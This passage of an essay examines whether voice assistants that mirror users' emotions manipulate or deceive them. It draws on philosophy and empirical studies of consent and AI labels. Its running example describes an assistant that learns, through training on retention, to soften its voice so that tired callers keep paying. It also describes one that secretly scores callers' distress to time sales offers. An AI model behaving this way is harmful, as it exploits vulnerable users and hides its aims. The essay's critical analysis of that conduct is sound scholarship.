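A system can have an incentive to manipulate people without doing so, because it may never learn the behaviour that would be rewarded. Manipulation can also arise without an incentive, as when a model trained to imitate recordings of pushy salespeople picks up their habits. Some incentives to influence people are welcome. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises, which would be useless if it had no incentive to change what the student believes.

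They therefore consider a notion of intent that makes no claim about machine minds. In this sense, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to distinguish systematic patterns from flukes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* adopts the same definition.

Carroll and colleagues mention a possible test, based on other researchers' work, of whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The streaming company could retrain its assistant on simulated callers who hang up when the assistant softens its voice. If the softening disappeared, that would suggest it had been there because it kept subscribers. If it remained, the model had more likely copied it from human speech. But in this test the system adapts during training. The finished assistant may soften its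 voice out of something like habit, with no plan for the call in progress. In that case, the training process responds to the objective, and the company designed that process and can stop it.

Harm is no easier to establish. If softening raises retention from 55% to 58%, as in the earlier example, at least three in every hundred tired callers who would have left now stay, but nobody can tell which ones. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action is harmful if the person would have been better off without it. A subscriber who watches films every night at half price may be no worse off, but another may forget about the subscription when the discount ends and pay $180 over the following year. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance what they want and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed, but note that a platform's interests can conflict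 with the answers.

Under Klenk's definition, the company is the manipulator if "some method" can mean whatever the training finds. The company aimed to make callers stay and disregarded whether the method would show them any reason to. The philosopher Marcia Baron's view, as Carroll and colleagues report it, fits the case even more closely. She holds that manipulators need not be aware of any intention to manipulate, so long as they intend to achieve an aim and are reckless about how. Krook gives manipulation three components: an intention to change a decision, an incentive to do so, and deniability. The learned version has a strong incentive and strong deniability but lacks the intention. No document mentions the softened voice, so the company can truthfully say that nobody asked for it.

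Retention can be an innocent target. Training might have taught the assistant to correct billing errors faster, and customers would have stayed for that. A call-centre manager who pays staff only for the subscribers they keep is not ordering them to coax customers with flattery. But a manager who pays this way and never listens to a call has no way of knowing whether they do. The company is in much the same position, except that it has no staff to share the blame.

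On that comparison, a company that trains on retention alone and releases the result untested is reckless. If it then measures the softening, finds that it keeps tired people subscribed and leaves it in place, the case becomes the sales version. This can happen without training on retention. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning can push a system towards manipulative strategies that raise profits, and a company that keeps whichever release loses the fewest subscribers is itself selecting for retention. They also insist that talk of a system's intent does not absolve its designers.

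Blaming the assistant itself is less promising. Klenk suggested in 2021 that machines might only be able to influence people carelessly, because most could not grasp causes, let alone reasons. That argument is much weaker now that language models can explain at length why someone might keep or cancel a subscription. The problem with the learned version is that its training never rewarded helping the caller see such reasons.

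### The defence from ordinary mirroring

People lower their voices at a sickbed and talk faster with an excited child, and people don't usually call this manipulation. Defenders of mirroring assistants can also argue that every voice has some pitch and pace, and that even a voice that never adapts affects people, so a company may as well choose the pitch and pace that suit the caller.

Some defenders of nudges argue in the same way. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, they say, so its manager may as well put the fruit there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car where passengers can't help bumping into one another. One passenger uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door, making him late for his interview. The bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the shove. Similarly, a company isn't entitled to pick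 the effect that makes tired people stay just because every voice has some effect. This reply removes an excuse but doesn't show that deliberate mirroring is wrong, and mirroring for clarity is as deliberate as mirroring for sales.

The everyday examples also differ from the sales version in their purpose. The students in Chartrand and Bargh's experiment copied their partners without noticing, so they can't have done it to get something from them. A friend at a sickbed may speak softly on purpose, but does so for the patient's sake. People often object when they learn that someone matched their manner to get something out of them. Ordinary mirroring is therefore a good defence of the clarity version and a fair defence of the comfort version.

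A voice assistant can learn to mirror users because doing so improves a company's retention figures, even if nobody planned it. Human mirroring is also unplanned, and it may persist because it is useful, if Chartrand and Bargh are right that it helps people belong. But when people mirror each other, both gain from getting along.

The fair comparison for a voice assistant that mirrors users' emotions to sell to them is a salesperson who was trained to match customers' speech and earns a commission. Some of the differences that critics have proposed between mirroring machines and people disappear in this comparison.

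A commercial aim distinguishes a sales voice assistant from a friend, but not from a human salesperson. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, observes that salespeople already persuade best through conversation that earns trust and uncovers a customer's reservations. He wants new rules for AI that sells through conversation, but he does not consider better upselling a threat to society and worries more about the same methods being used for propaganda. The customer's expectations also matter. She is on her guard in a car showroom, but perhaps less so when she calls to cancel something.

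Krook argues that an AI system can do far more damage than a person because it can target thousands or millions of people at once, and this is partly right. In the cancellation example, 3,000 extra subscribers at $7.50 each would bring in $22,500 a month for every 100,000 tired callers. But a company with thousands of clerks and one training manual also operates at scale, and the total does not make any single call worse. The assistant differs from the clerks in being uniform. A customer who dislikes one clerk can ring back and get another, but every caller to the assistant gets the same policy.

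The other difference, Krook writes, is that AI can mirror a user more accurately than a person can, using data that people could not interpret, such as typing speed. This is doubtful for emotion in a voice. The software in Jeong and colleagues' experiment missed most of the angry sentences, and an experienced clerk might well do better.

The company's main advantage over a clerk is that it can measure results. A clerk who takes 40 calls a day and raises retention from 55% to 58% keeps about one extra subscriber a day, while chance moves the daily count by about three in either direction. The clerk would need months to notice that a softer voice worked. A company with 100,000 recorded calls would see the effect at once, and could then adjust the voice by amounts too small for a clerk to reproduce. It could also put a cruder version of the finding in its training manual for clerks, so the advantage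 comes from the data as much as from the machine.

An assistant can also tailor itself to several people at once. Rosenberg describes a short film, *Privacy Lost*, in which a family in a restaurant wears AI glasses. Each member sees a different virtual server, which reads that person's emotional cues to sell them more. A human waiter has to present himself the same way to the whole table, and the family can discuss him afterwards.

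The one-sidedness of an assistant's mirroring is a stronger objection than its scale. When two people talk, each can read the other. A salesperson's voice may reveal boredom, impatience or embarrassment, and a customer who notices can learn something about the offer. Training hides some of these signs but seldom all of them. A voice assistant's software measures the caller's voice, but she can learn nothing from the assistant's voice about the people who designed it. She may adjust her speech to match the assistant's, as people do with artificial voices, but that doesn't help her learn what the company wants.

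A voice assistant also does not share the user's vulnerability, as a person would. Someone who matches a sad friend's mood often ends up a little sad, and risks a rebuff. Even a salesperson working on commission can feel ashamed of pressing an exhausted customer, or dread her complaint. When a voice assistant makes the offer, the company still risks its reputation, but there is no salesperson to feel ashamed. This difference holds whether or not the assistant feels anything, as long as it loses nothing when the customer refuses.

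These restraints often fail in people, and many salespeople already manipulate customers by Klenk's definition, so the sales assistant could match their standard and still be manipulative. But a clerk who hears that a caller is close to tears can decide to skip the offer, cancel the subscription and lose the commission. An assistant that has learned from earlier calls responds to the same distress with the tone that kept those callers subscribed. A company could restore some of the clerk's discretion by instructing the assistant to make no offer to anyone who sounds distressed, but it would then lose the customers whom the softened voice persuades to stay.

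## Whether simulated feeling deceives the user

In the comfort version of the cancellation call, the assistant says in a low voice that this sounds like a miserable end to a long day. The remark is true, but if a friend said it in that voice, the caller would assume the friend felt sorry for her. Critics of emotional assistants think she may assume the same of the machine.

The argument that simulated feeling deceives the user has three steps. A sympathetic tone signals that the speaker feels something for the listener. The assistant feels nothing, or nothing that anyone can vouch for. The tone therefore misleads the listener. Because of the qualification in the second step, the argument can hold despite some doubt about what machines feel. A jeweller who sells an untested ring as gold misleads the buyer about what he knows, even if the ring turns out to be gold.

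Krook applies this argument to mirroring. He writes that people who look sad at a funeral or happy at a wedding signal empathy and are liked for it, but that mirroring is "seen as positive only if it is genuine". In his view, a chatbot's empathy is false, so the rapport is false too, and users end up trusting a chatbot that has not earned their trust.

Krook gives no source for the claim about genuineness, and it is doubtful as psychology because Chartrand and Bargh's students warmed to a confederate who had been told to copy them. The claim is more plausible as a prediction of how people would react if they found out that the mirroring wasn't genuine. A widow would probably think less of a guest if she learned that he had rehearsed his sad face in the car.

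In *Chatbots shouldn't use emojis* (*Nature*, March 2023), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that people respond instinctively to anything that looks like a face, so a laughing emoji pleases them even when nobody has laughed. She calls chatbots that use one "doubly deceptive", because they are not laughing and cannot laugh. People fake feelings too, but others can usually guess at their motives and hold them to account. Véliz wants chatbots to avoid emotive language and to be noticeably different from humans.

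Véliz observed in 2023 that ChatGPT did not use emojis spontaneously. OpenAI has since changed direction. In October 2025, Nautilus' *Your Chatbot "Friend" Is Only Pretending to Like You* quoted the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that ChatGPT should "use a ton of emoji, or act like a friend" for users who want that.

Véliz's argument against emojis applies even more strongly to voices than to text, since emojis only partly make up for the tone that writing lacks. Her remedy of removing them is harder to apply to voices, because all speech has a tone. Even if an assistant never laughed, sighed or caught its breath, listeners would still hear its even voice as calm or cold.

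At a Harvard event reported in Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* (2026), Véliz added that simulated empathy lulls users into thinking that a chatbot understands them and has their best interests at heart. A user may know that the assistant feels nothing and still believe it has her best interests at heart.

### What the deception is about

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher defines a robot as deceptive when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves an ulterior end, either the robot's or someone else's. He writes about robots with bodies, but the definition works as well for a voice on the phone.

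A machine can deceive people about the outside world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell a treatment. Danaher thinks the same rules apply to this kind of deception whether a machine or a person does it. Mirroring rarely deceives people in this way by itself, though tone can contribute. If the assistant uses a hushed, grave voice to list the programmes the caller will lose, it implies that the loss is serious.

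A machine can also signal a feeling or ability that it lacks, which Danaher calls superficial state deception. Krook and Véliz make this charge, but Danaher thinks it usually fails. His partner can't look inside him to check that he loves her, so she has to judge by his behaviour, and he argues that people should judge machines the same way. In his view, if a robot consistently and fully behaves as if it cares about someone, that person is entitled to treat the care as genuine. This view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, concerns what people have good reason to believe and leaves open what feelings really are.

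Danaher's standard supports the cancellation assistant less than it first appears to. Inconsistent behaviour counts against a machine, and he says that a machine that shows affection but acts against its user's interests may be a false friend. In the sales version, the assistant sounds concerned about a tired woman and then delays the cancellation she asked for. A defender could reply that offering her half-price television is kind. But a five-minute call provides very little behaviour to judge by, and Danaher himself says that painted eyes are no reason to think a robot can see.

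Finally, a machine can use a signal to conceal an ability it has. Danaher's example, taken from earlier work on robots and privacy, is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. He calls this "hidden state deception" and considers it the most serious of the three.

### A sympathetic voice that keeps score

Suppose a caller describes a second charge, and the assistant says softly that this must be really frustrating. Meanwhile, the software rates her distress at 82 out of 100, saves the score to her account and withholds a half-price offer until the score falls below 50.

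This differs from the robot with the hidden camera, whose averted eyes falsely suggest that nobody is looking. A sympathetic voice suggests that someone has noticed the caller's distress, and the software has in fact detected it. But she doesn't expect the software to score her distress, store the record and use both to time a sale. People normally assume that a sympathetic listener pays attention to their mood in order to respond to it. Using their mood to time a sale violates that expectation for the company's benefit, so the voice meets Danaher's definition. A designer could check how much the concealment matters by asking whether callers would talk the same way if the voice read out their scores.

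If the version designed for clarity measures the caller's pace, slows down and discards the measurement, it conceals very little from her, and what it conceals is for her benefit. A flat, mechanical voice that kept the same scores as the sympathetic one would create just as serious a privacy problem, but it would not make her less cautious by seeming concerned.

In the learned version, there may be no score, and perhaps nobody meant to hide that the assistant times its offer by the caller's mood. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception does not require intention, because a person can acquire a false belief without anyone planning it. They consider deception wrong when it harms individuals or society.

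Danaher ranks hidden abilities as the most serious deception because he thinks concealing them may be a betrayal. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Avishai Margalit between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as friendship. A contract can set out most of what people owe each other in a thin relation. A thick relation rests on shared history and a sense of belonging, and it carries duties of loyalty that other considerations cannot easily override. Betrayal gives the person betrayed reason to reconsider what the whole relation meant.

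By this standard, scoring the cancellation caller is wrong but hardly a betrayal, since she has only a slight relationship with the streaming service. But the widower who talks to an assistant every evening would have reason to doubt two months of kindness if he learned that the app had been rating his grief to decide when to offer him a premium plan. Danaher holds that companies that sell machines as companions must accept a companion's duties. He adds that the law already imposes duties of loyalty on some professionals, such as lawyers, and might extend them to machines in similar roles.

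Danaher says his argument depends on accepting that a machine's friendship can be real. If all such relationships are fake, he thinks, it is hard to explain why betraying one is especially bad. But victims of romance fraud were never in a real relationship either, and they have good reason to feel betrayed by the person who invented it. The company could betray the widower in the same way, whatever the assistant feels. Danaher also suggests asking whose motives a machine's signals serve, as Roxane might have asked about the love letters Cyrano de Bergerac wrote for another man. That question makes sense even if machine friendship is impossible.

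### Make-believe

One defence of simulated feeling compares it to fiction. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's account of fiction as a game of make-believe. Children playing doctor treat a cup as a stethoscope, and viewers of a horror film feel afraid of snakes they know are not there. Users can play a similar game with a chatbot's words. One woman compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance novels, which people enjoy "even though you know it's not true". If users are pretending, they don't hold a false belief that anyone could exploit.

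Some users respond to simulated feeling as they would to fiction, so they need not be seen as deluded. *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015) points out that nobody objects to children's films in which bears and rabbits talk about their feelings. It also warns that it is paternalistic for philosophers to tell contented robot owners that their experience is an illusion.

Voinea and colleagues nevertheless hold companies responsible for harm they could have foreseen. Unlike a novel, which ends and is the same for every reader, a chatbot is always available, adapts to one user and comments on that user's real life, in a window that looks like the one used for friends' messages. They call this "leaky" fiction and suspect that companies weaken the boundary between fiction and reality for commercial reasons. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, likewise conclude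 that the comparison with fiction offers insight but does not resolve the ethical concerns.

The defence that users knowingly take part in a fiction is weakest for service calls. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, uses stage magic to analyse speaking machines. A magician's audience has chosen to watch an illusion, and someone who downloads a companion app has arguably done much the same, but a customer who phones to stop a payment has not agreed to any pretence.

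A user who knowingly plays along with simulated feeling can still be deceived about its purpose. In *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked by a chatbot?*, Emilia Kaczmarek imagines a man who knows that his AI girlfriend is a bot but not that its designers made it affectionate to sell him the premium version or extract his data. She considers this clearly deceptive. Well-meant displays of feeling, by contrast, deceive only in a weak sense that would cover any virtual assistant with a sympathetic manner.

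### Knowing and responding anyway

A show of feeling can affect some users even when they neither believe in it nor pretend to. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 people in the United States who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. Almost all of them described it as a programmed imitation, and most said that a chatbot could not share their feelings or care about them. But its detailed understanding and useful advice led them to disclose more sensitive information. One said that you "kind of get to fake yourself into believing" in the empathy because it is comforting.

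The interviews can't show how common this is, because the researchers recruited only people who had already perceived empathy and relied on self-reports. Other work suggests that the pattern is not unusual. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the tendency to see human qualities in machines as largely involuntary, and cites research in which people placed more emotional trust in a realistic voice than in a synthetic one. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) says that even fully aware users can form deep attachments.

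Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, restate the charge of deception as one of "affective misinformation", which occurs when an AI's appearance of understanding is not balanced by the user's recognition that it does not feel. But most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed recognized that the chatbot did not feel and confided in it anyway, so it is hard to say that anyone had misinformed them about its feelings.

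The same difficulty arises in a study Véliz herself cites, in which people using an honesty box paid more for tea and coffee when a photograph of a pair of eyes hung nearby. Presumably none of them thought the photograph could see. If the finding holds, the photograph changed their behaviour without giving them a false belief, and a sympathetic voice may do the same. Such influence could still be manipulation on some of the accounts described earlier, but it is not deception about feelings. This possibility is also a reason to doubt that a label would be enough to protect people.

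Such users may still wrongly assume that an assistant that sounds like a therapist will keep what they say confidential, as a therapist would. One interviewee contrasted chatbots with health professionals, whom the law requires to keep patients' information safe. A mistake about confidentiality could harm users far more than a mistake about whether the software feels sorry for them.

### Tone as politeness

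Another reply is that a sympathetic tone doesn't report a feeling. Many funeral guests hardly knew the person who died but look grave out of respect. A shop assistant who says "I'm sorry to hear that" is following a convention, and customers know it. *Are emotional robots deceptive?* argues that it matters more for emotional responses to suit the situation than to be authentic, and that a friendly manner is enough for many service robots. Danaher discusses Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel's related view that emotional signals mainly help people coordinate with each other. A slower voice might simply let the caller know she can take her time.

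This is a good defence of ordinary courtesy and of the clarity version. It is less convincing for mirroring, because a convention is harmless only when both sides recognise it. Readers discount "yours sincerely" because they know everyone gets it. When an assistant lowers its voice to match a caller's, it seems to respond to her in particular, and she probably won't notice the matching, so she can't discount it. Politeness is also a weaker defence as the words become more personal. It might excuse the remark about a miserable end to a long day, but "I'm here for you", which Bhat and Long found Claude telling a lonely user, goes well beyond good manners.

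### Paid warmth

Companies also pay people to sound as if they care. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study of flight attendants and bill collectors, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this emotional labour. Workers manage their feelings, or the appearance of them, as part of the job. Hochschild distinguished surface acting, in which a worker only displays the feeling, from deep acting, in which the worker tries to feel it. A flight attendant who is deep acting might imagine that a rude passenger is frightened of flying and so come to feel some real sympathy.

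It seems unfair to condemn an assistant for saying "that must be so frustrating" if a call-centre clerk may say it forty times a day without feeling it. Véliz would answer that the clerk could have felt it. That is true, but it makes little difference to a caller whose clerk is faking sympathy, since nobody feels sorry for her during the call either way. The difference matters more when something goes wrong, because a clerk who hears that a caller's husband has just died will usually feel real sympathy.

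The comparison may also count against the clerk's employer. If a company trains its staff to feign concern so that customers become less wary, replacing the staff with software doesn't make the practice honest. Hochschild worried mainly about the workers, who could become estranged from their own feelings. Her concern gives companies a better argument for automation than the claim that everyone fakes concern, since an assistant could spare people hours of forced cheerfulness, provided that it has no feelings to strain.

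### Uncertainty about what the machine feels

The sources disagree about whether a machine can feel. Véliz says that chatbots cannot. Danaher quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle's view that "simulated feeling is never feeling", but replies that biology gives no good reason to accept a dog's whimper as genuine and reject a robot's, if the robot's behaviour is equally rich and consistent. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) describes the question of whether AI companions can empathise as one of the most contested in its field. Cao and colleagues decline to judge whether chatbots have any kind of empathy.

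The dog comparison has a weakness. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, language models learn from text in which people describe their own feelings, so they can produce such descriptions by imitation. A dog does not learn to whimper this way. Fluent sympathy is therefore weaker evidence of feeling in a model than whimpering is in a dog, but it is not evidence that the model feels nothing. This evidence does not justify a critic's claim that the assistant certainly has no feelings or a company's claim that the assistant cares.

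For some assistants, uncertainty about whether the system has feelings hardly affects the charge of deception. Under the matching rule described earlier, the assistant's pitch depends only on the caller's voice and on numbers a designer chose, so the pitch would not express feelings even if the language model that writes the words had them. This argument doesn't apply to an end-to-end model, which produces the words and the tone together. Its makers would have much less basis for saying what feeling, if any, a softened voice expresses.

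## What valid consent would require and what disclosure achieves

A company can find out what its assistant does and ask callers whether they mind, even if it doesn't know what the assistant feels, if anything. If the woman in the cancellation call had agreed to a voice that adapts to her mood, the charge of manipulation would seem weaker. How much weaker depends on how she came to agree, a problem doctors and researchers have worked on for decades.

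The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent essential for experiments on people. The Belmont Report, which a US government commission published in 1979, divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. These three elements and two further requirements from the Code make up the five usual conditions for valid consent: the person must receive the information that matters to her decision, understand it, decide without pressure, have the capacity to weigh the decision when she makes it, and stay free to withdraw afterwards.

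An agreement can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A patient who signs a clear form just after taking a sedative has the information but may lack the capacity to consent. A caller who hears "press 1 for our adaptive assistant, or hold for forty minutes" understands the choice, but the wait pressures her to accept the assistant.

A voice assistant shouldn't need a signed consent form for every change of tone. Research ethics rules already allow simpler consent when the risk is small, as it is when an assistant softens its voice in a five-minute call about $15. A widower who talks to an assistant every evening faces a larger risk, so he has a stronger claim to a proper explanation.

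### Three things a user might agree to

A user who agrees to "an emotionally adaptive assistant" could be agreeing to any of three things: that the company may sense her emotion from her voice, that the assistant may adapt its voice to hers, or that the adaptation may serve a particular aim, such as helping her follow an explanation or keeping her subscribed.

People can reasonably give one permission and refuse another. A man with poor hearing may want an assistant that slows down when he does but object to a stored record of his moods. Someone else may not care who measures her voice as long as nobody uses the measurements to sell her anything. Companies can also build these functions separately. An assistant can match a caller's pitch without classifying the caller's emotion, and a company can score callers' distress while its assistant speaks to everyone in the same voice.

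Ordinary terms of service deal mostly with recordings and data. The wording in this table is invented, but most customers will have seen something like it.

| Wording | Covers sensing emotion? | Covers adapting the voice? | Covers the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We may record calls for quality and training" | No | No | No |
| "We analyse voice data to provide and improve our services" | Arguably | No | Only vaguely |
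| "We may personalise your experience" | No | Arguably | No |
| "Our assistant responds to your tone of voice" | Yes | Yes | No |

The clarity and sales versions of the assistant could run under the same terms, even though a caller might accept the first and refuse the second. A phrase such as "improve our services" could mean clearer explanations or fewer cancellations.

More detailed wording would give callers more information but not much more understanding, because most people accept terms without reading them. Callers also don't control the settings and prompts that can turn mirroring on, so in practice the streaming company accepts mirroring on their behalf.

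If the assistant learned to soften its voice during training, the company can't honestly explain why it does so until someone has tested the behavior. But the company knows what it rewarded, so from the first day it could tell callers that it trained the assistant to keep people subscribed.

### Why a yes may not be enough

According to the review *The Functionality of Spontaneous Mimicry and Its Influences on Affiliation*, people do not notice when others mimic them. They can still consent to it beforehand, as a patient consents to surgery under anaesthetic. The patient can't object during the operation, so she relies on the surgeon to keep to what they agreed. A caller to a retention department is free to object to the mirroring, but if she can't hear it, nothing prompts her to do so. She too has to rely on the other party, and the department has much less reason than a surgeon to put her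 interests first.

Agreement in advance is also weak because someone who switches on an adaptive voice in a cheerful week can't foresee how it will affect her after a bereavement. The assistant could ask again whenever her mood changed, but it would have to sense her mood to know when to ask, and a question about settings is a poor response to someone in tears. Products can also change after users agree to them. When OpenAI moves users of ChatGPT's older voices to GPT-Live, their earlier choice will be weak evidence of whether they want a voice that murmurs while they talk.

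If a voice assistant asks for consent in a warm voice, saying no might feel rude. For example, it may have already slowed down for the caller when it softly asks, "Is it all right if I go at your pace?" People were polite to the computers in Nass, Moon and Carney's experiments, and callers may be just as polite to a machine that asks for permission. The company could ask more fairly by text message, or in a neutral voice before any emotion sensing begins.

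A voice assistant in a kitchen picks up everyone in the room, including people who never had a chance to agree to having their voices measured. If the account holder has accepted emotional adaptation and her brother comes in shouting, the software may measure his anger and the assistant may respond to it. Research on these devices also covers a narrow part of the world. In *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants*, Seymour, Zhan and colleagues (2023) reviewed 117 papers. Of the 85 that had human participants, 94% drew them mostly or entirely from North America and Europe. Families elsewhere may expect something quite different from a device that listens to their guests.

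Researchers who study children normally ask for a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. OpenAI lets parents decide whether their teenager can use ChatGPT Voice. Its launch announcement doesn't describe a separate choice about how far the voice may adapt to the teenager.

Distress does not by itself remove a person's capacity to decide. The woman in the cancellation call can decide to cancel, and it would be insulting to treat her as if she couldn't. But a tired person may agree to anything that ends the conversation sooner. The people a comforting voice would help most may also be the least able to consider whether they want one. Chavan and colleagues see a similar conflict for children, elderly people and people with mental health problems, who could gain a great deal from emotional AI but are at more risk of manipulation. Limiting what the voice may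 do will probably protect these users better than asking them more questions.

Psychologists have a partial answer for cases where an explanation would spoil the effect. Chartrand and Bargh, for example, could hardly have told participants beforehand that a confederate would copy their posture. The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold some information if the study needs it, any undisclosed risks are minimal, and they plan to debrief participants afterwards where appropriate. A streaming company could similarly debrief a caller with a message saying that the assistant adapted its voice and giving her a fortnight to reverse her decision. This would give her a second chance to decide, though it wouldn't turn her earlier ignorance into consent. The company would also lack the researchers' excuse, because it stayed silent during the call to keep her money.

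### Agreeing to be manipulated

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account makes it almost impossible to consent to manipulation, because it requires the influence to be hidden. Klenk's account allows for consent, since a caller could tell an openly indifferent company to go ahead. Her permission might then make the manipulation acceptable.

Hypnosis is a useful comparison. Someone who sees a hypnotherapist to stop smoking agrees to be influenced by something other than reasons. She already has reasons to stop and wants help acting on them. She chose the aim, she knows roughly what will happen, and a week later she can judge the result by whether she is still smoking. If the hypnotherapist also slipped in a suggestion to book ten more sessions, her consent wouldn't cover it, even though the technique and the voice were the same.

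Psychotherapists also use methods that they don't announce at every step. A therapist may slow her speech or repeat a client's phrase, and explaining each technique as she used it would ruin the session. The client has agreed to the general approach and to goals they discuss together. Professional rules also forbid the therapist from exploiting the client's trust for her own benefit, for example by using it to sell him something.

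Consent to a persuasive voice is therefore possible when the user sets the aim. A caller might say, "I always cancel things when I'm in a bad mood and then regret it, so try to talk me out of it." An assistant that then used its gentlest voice would be doing what she asked. The caller in the running example asked to cancel, but the sales version uses the same voice to get a different result. Even if she had agreed to "an adaptive voice", that would not cover the sales attempt, just as agreeing to hypnosis does not cover the extra sessions.

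Film audiences barely notice how the music affects them and don't complain about it, which a defender of emotional mirroring could cite as a precedent. But these audiences know that composers do this, and they bought a ticket for the experience. They might well complain if the music were used to sell them subscriptions.

Withdrawing consent is a harder problem, because a voice that makes people less likely to refuse an offer may also make them less likely to ask for a different voice. The smoker can think about her treatment at home between sessions, but the caller has to reconsider while the assistant is still talking, unless the company allows time afterwards.

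### Telling people that it is a machine

Disclosure demands less than consent because the company only has to inform people and leave them to respond. It might tell them that they are talking to a machine, that the machine adapts to their emotion, or why it does so. Most experiments have tested only the first.

In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran an early test with a chatbot much cruder than today's. It tried to persuade 790 online workers to give some of their $2 payment to the charity Save the Children. Some participants saw it named "Jessie" and others "Jessie (bot)", and the name appeared with every message, at least ten times in all. Afterwards, 36.1% of those shown "Jessie (bot)" said their partner was human, compared with 34.3% of those shown "Jessie". One participant who missed or disbelieved the label cited the "heartfelt" replies. Many of the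 chatbot's replies came from conversations between real people.

Participants who believed that Jessie was human were more likely to donate. Shi and colleagues then compared only those who had believed the name they saw, about half the total. Among them, the odds of a donation were about 40% lower with the "(bot)" label. The label may not explain the whole difference, because those who took plain "Jessie" for a human were the third of their group who found the conversation most convincing, and such people may be more willing to give anyway. Comparing everyone who saw one name with everyone who saw the other would avoid this problem, and the paper reports no overall effect of the label on donations.

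The experiment also tested personal questions, such as whether the participant had children. These seemed to encourage donations when people thought they were talking to a human, but not when they thought it was a bot. So knowing that a partner is a machine might weaken some ways of building rapport, but people may not know this even when the machine is labelled.

Later studies found that people value sympathy less when they think a machine wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, found this even though AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did. Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* describes nine studies in which more than 6,000 participants found identical replies more supportive and caring when they believed a human had written them. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception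 of digital medical advice*, an "AI" label lowered readers' ratings of the advice's empathy by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a label crediting both a human and an AI lowered them by nearly as much.

These effects are real but fairly small. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) separated the effect of the label from that of the words. They took relationship advice written by people and by GPT-4, labelled some of each "human" and some "AI", and asked online participants to rate it on five-point scales. Their first experiment found no significant effect of the label. In the second, they showed a label and an icon on every page and analysed ratings from 500 people. Advice labelled as human scored 3.91 for quality, and advice labelled as AI scored 3.60. The actual author made a bigger difference, with GPT-4's advice scoring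 4.05 and the human advice 3.46. A company could therefore lose some goodwill by labelling its assistant as AI, but gain back more than that with better wording.

The label lowered ratings of whether the author seemed to share the reader's feelings, but had no significant effect on whether the author seemed to recognise them. This fits what Cao and colleagues heard in their interviews. People who learn that an assistant is a machine may stop believing it feels for them but still think it understands them. In the cancellation call, believing that the assistant understands her could be enough to make the caller trust its offer.

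Festor and colleagues also excluded 288 of the first experiment's 931 participants because they couldn't correctly recall their instructions after a task that took about nine minutes. The people told that the author was an AI apparently remembered best. If the three groups started out equal in size, about one in seven of that group failed the check, compared with half of those told nothing about the author. Even at the lower rate, many users would forget a disclosure before the end of a conversation.

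Labels can also increase trust. Krook cites a 2023 experiment, funded by Meta, that tested notices of the kind European law was about to require. People trusted an application more when they knew it used AI, but the notices didn't change how much they felt in control. They may have taken the notice as a sign of honesty, or thought AI was good at the task. Krook also cites a study in which radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, while less expert doctors did not. Labels may therefore be less likely to make people cautious about subjects they know little about.

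Labels changed the ratings in several of these experiments, so UX Magazine's *Your users know it's a machine* goes too far in arguing that a label corrects what people believe about a system without affecting how they respond to it. But the labels rarely changed ratings enough to make the AI's sympathy unwelcome. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found that outside readers rated AI replies as more compassionate even when they knew who had written each one.

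A label can also be valuable because it lets people choose. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined a painful event, such as a father's sudden death, and then picked a card from one of two decks, accurately marked "HUMAN" and "AI". In the first three of the four studies, they picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study and by about 0.2 in the third, which used human replies selected for their quality.

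Wenger and colleagues' participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so people who often picked AI had more influence on its ratings. Still, many people evidently want a human reply even when a machine's would please them more. A company that hides that a reply came from a machine takes that choice away, whatever effect the reply has. In a commentary for businesses, the Harvard D3 Institute warns that transparency about AI may reduce engagement, which gives companies a reason not to disclose it.

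Nearly all of these studies used text, and many participants imagined someone else's trouble or judged replies to it. A real caller close to tears may respond differently to both the voice and the label.

Software can also add a disclosure that listeners can't hear. Since July 31, 2026, OpenAI has put SynthID, a hidden watermark, into supported audio from GPT-Live, and anyone with a recording can check for it with a public tool. This could help a journalist or a court establish that a voice was artificial, but it doesn't alert a customer during a call.

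### Telling people that the voice adapts

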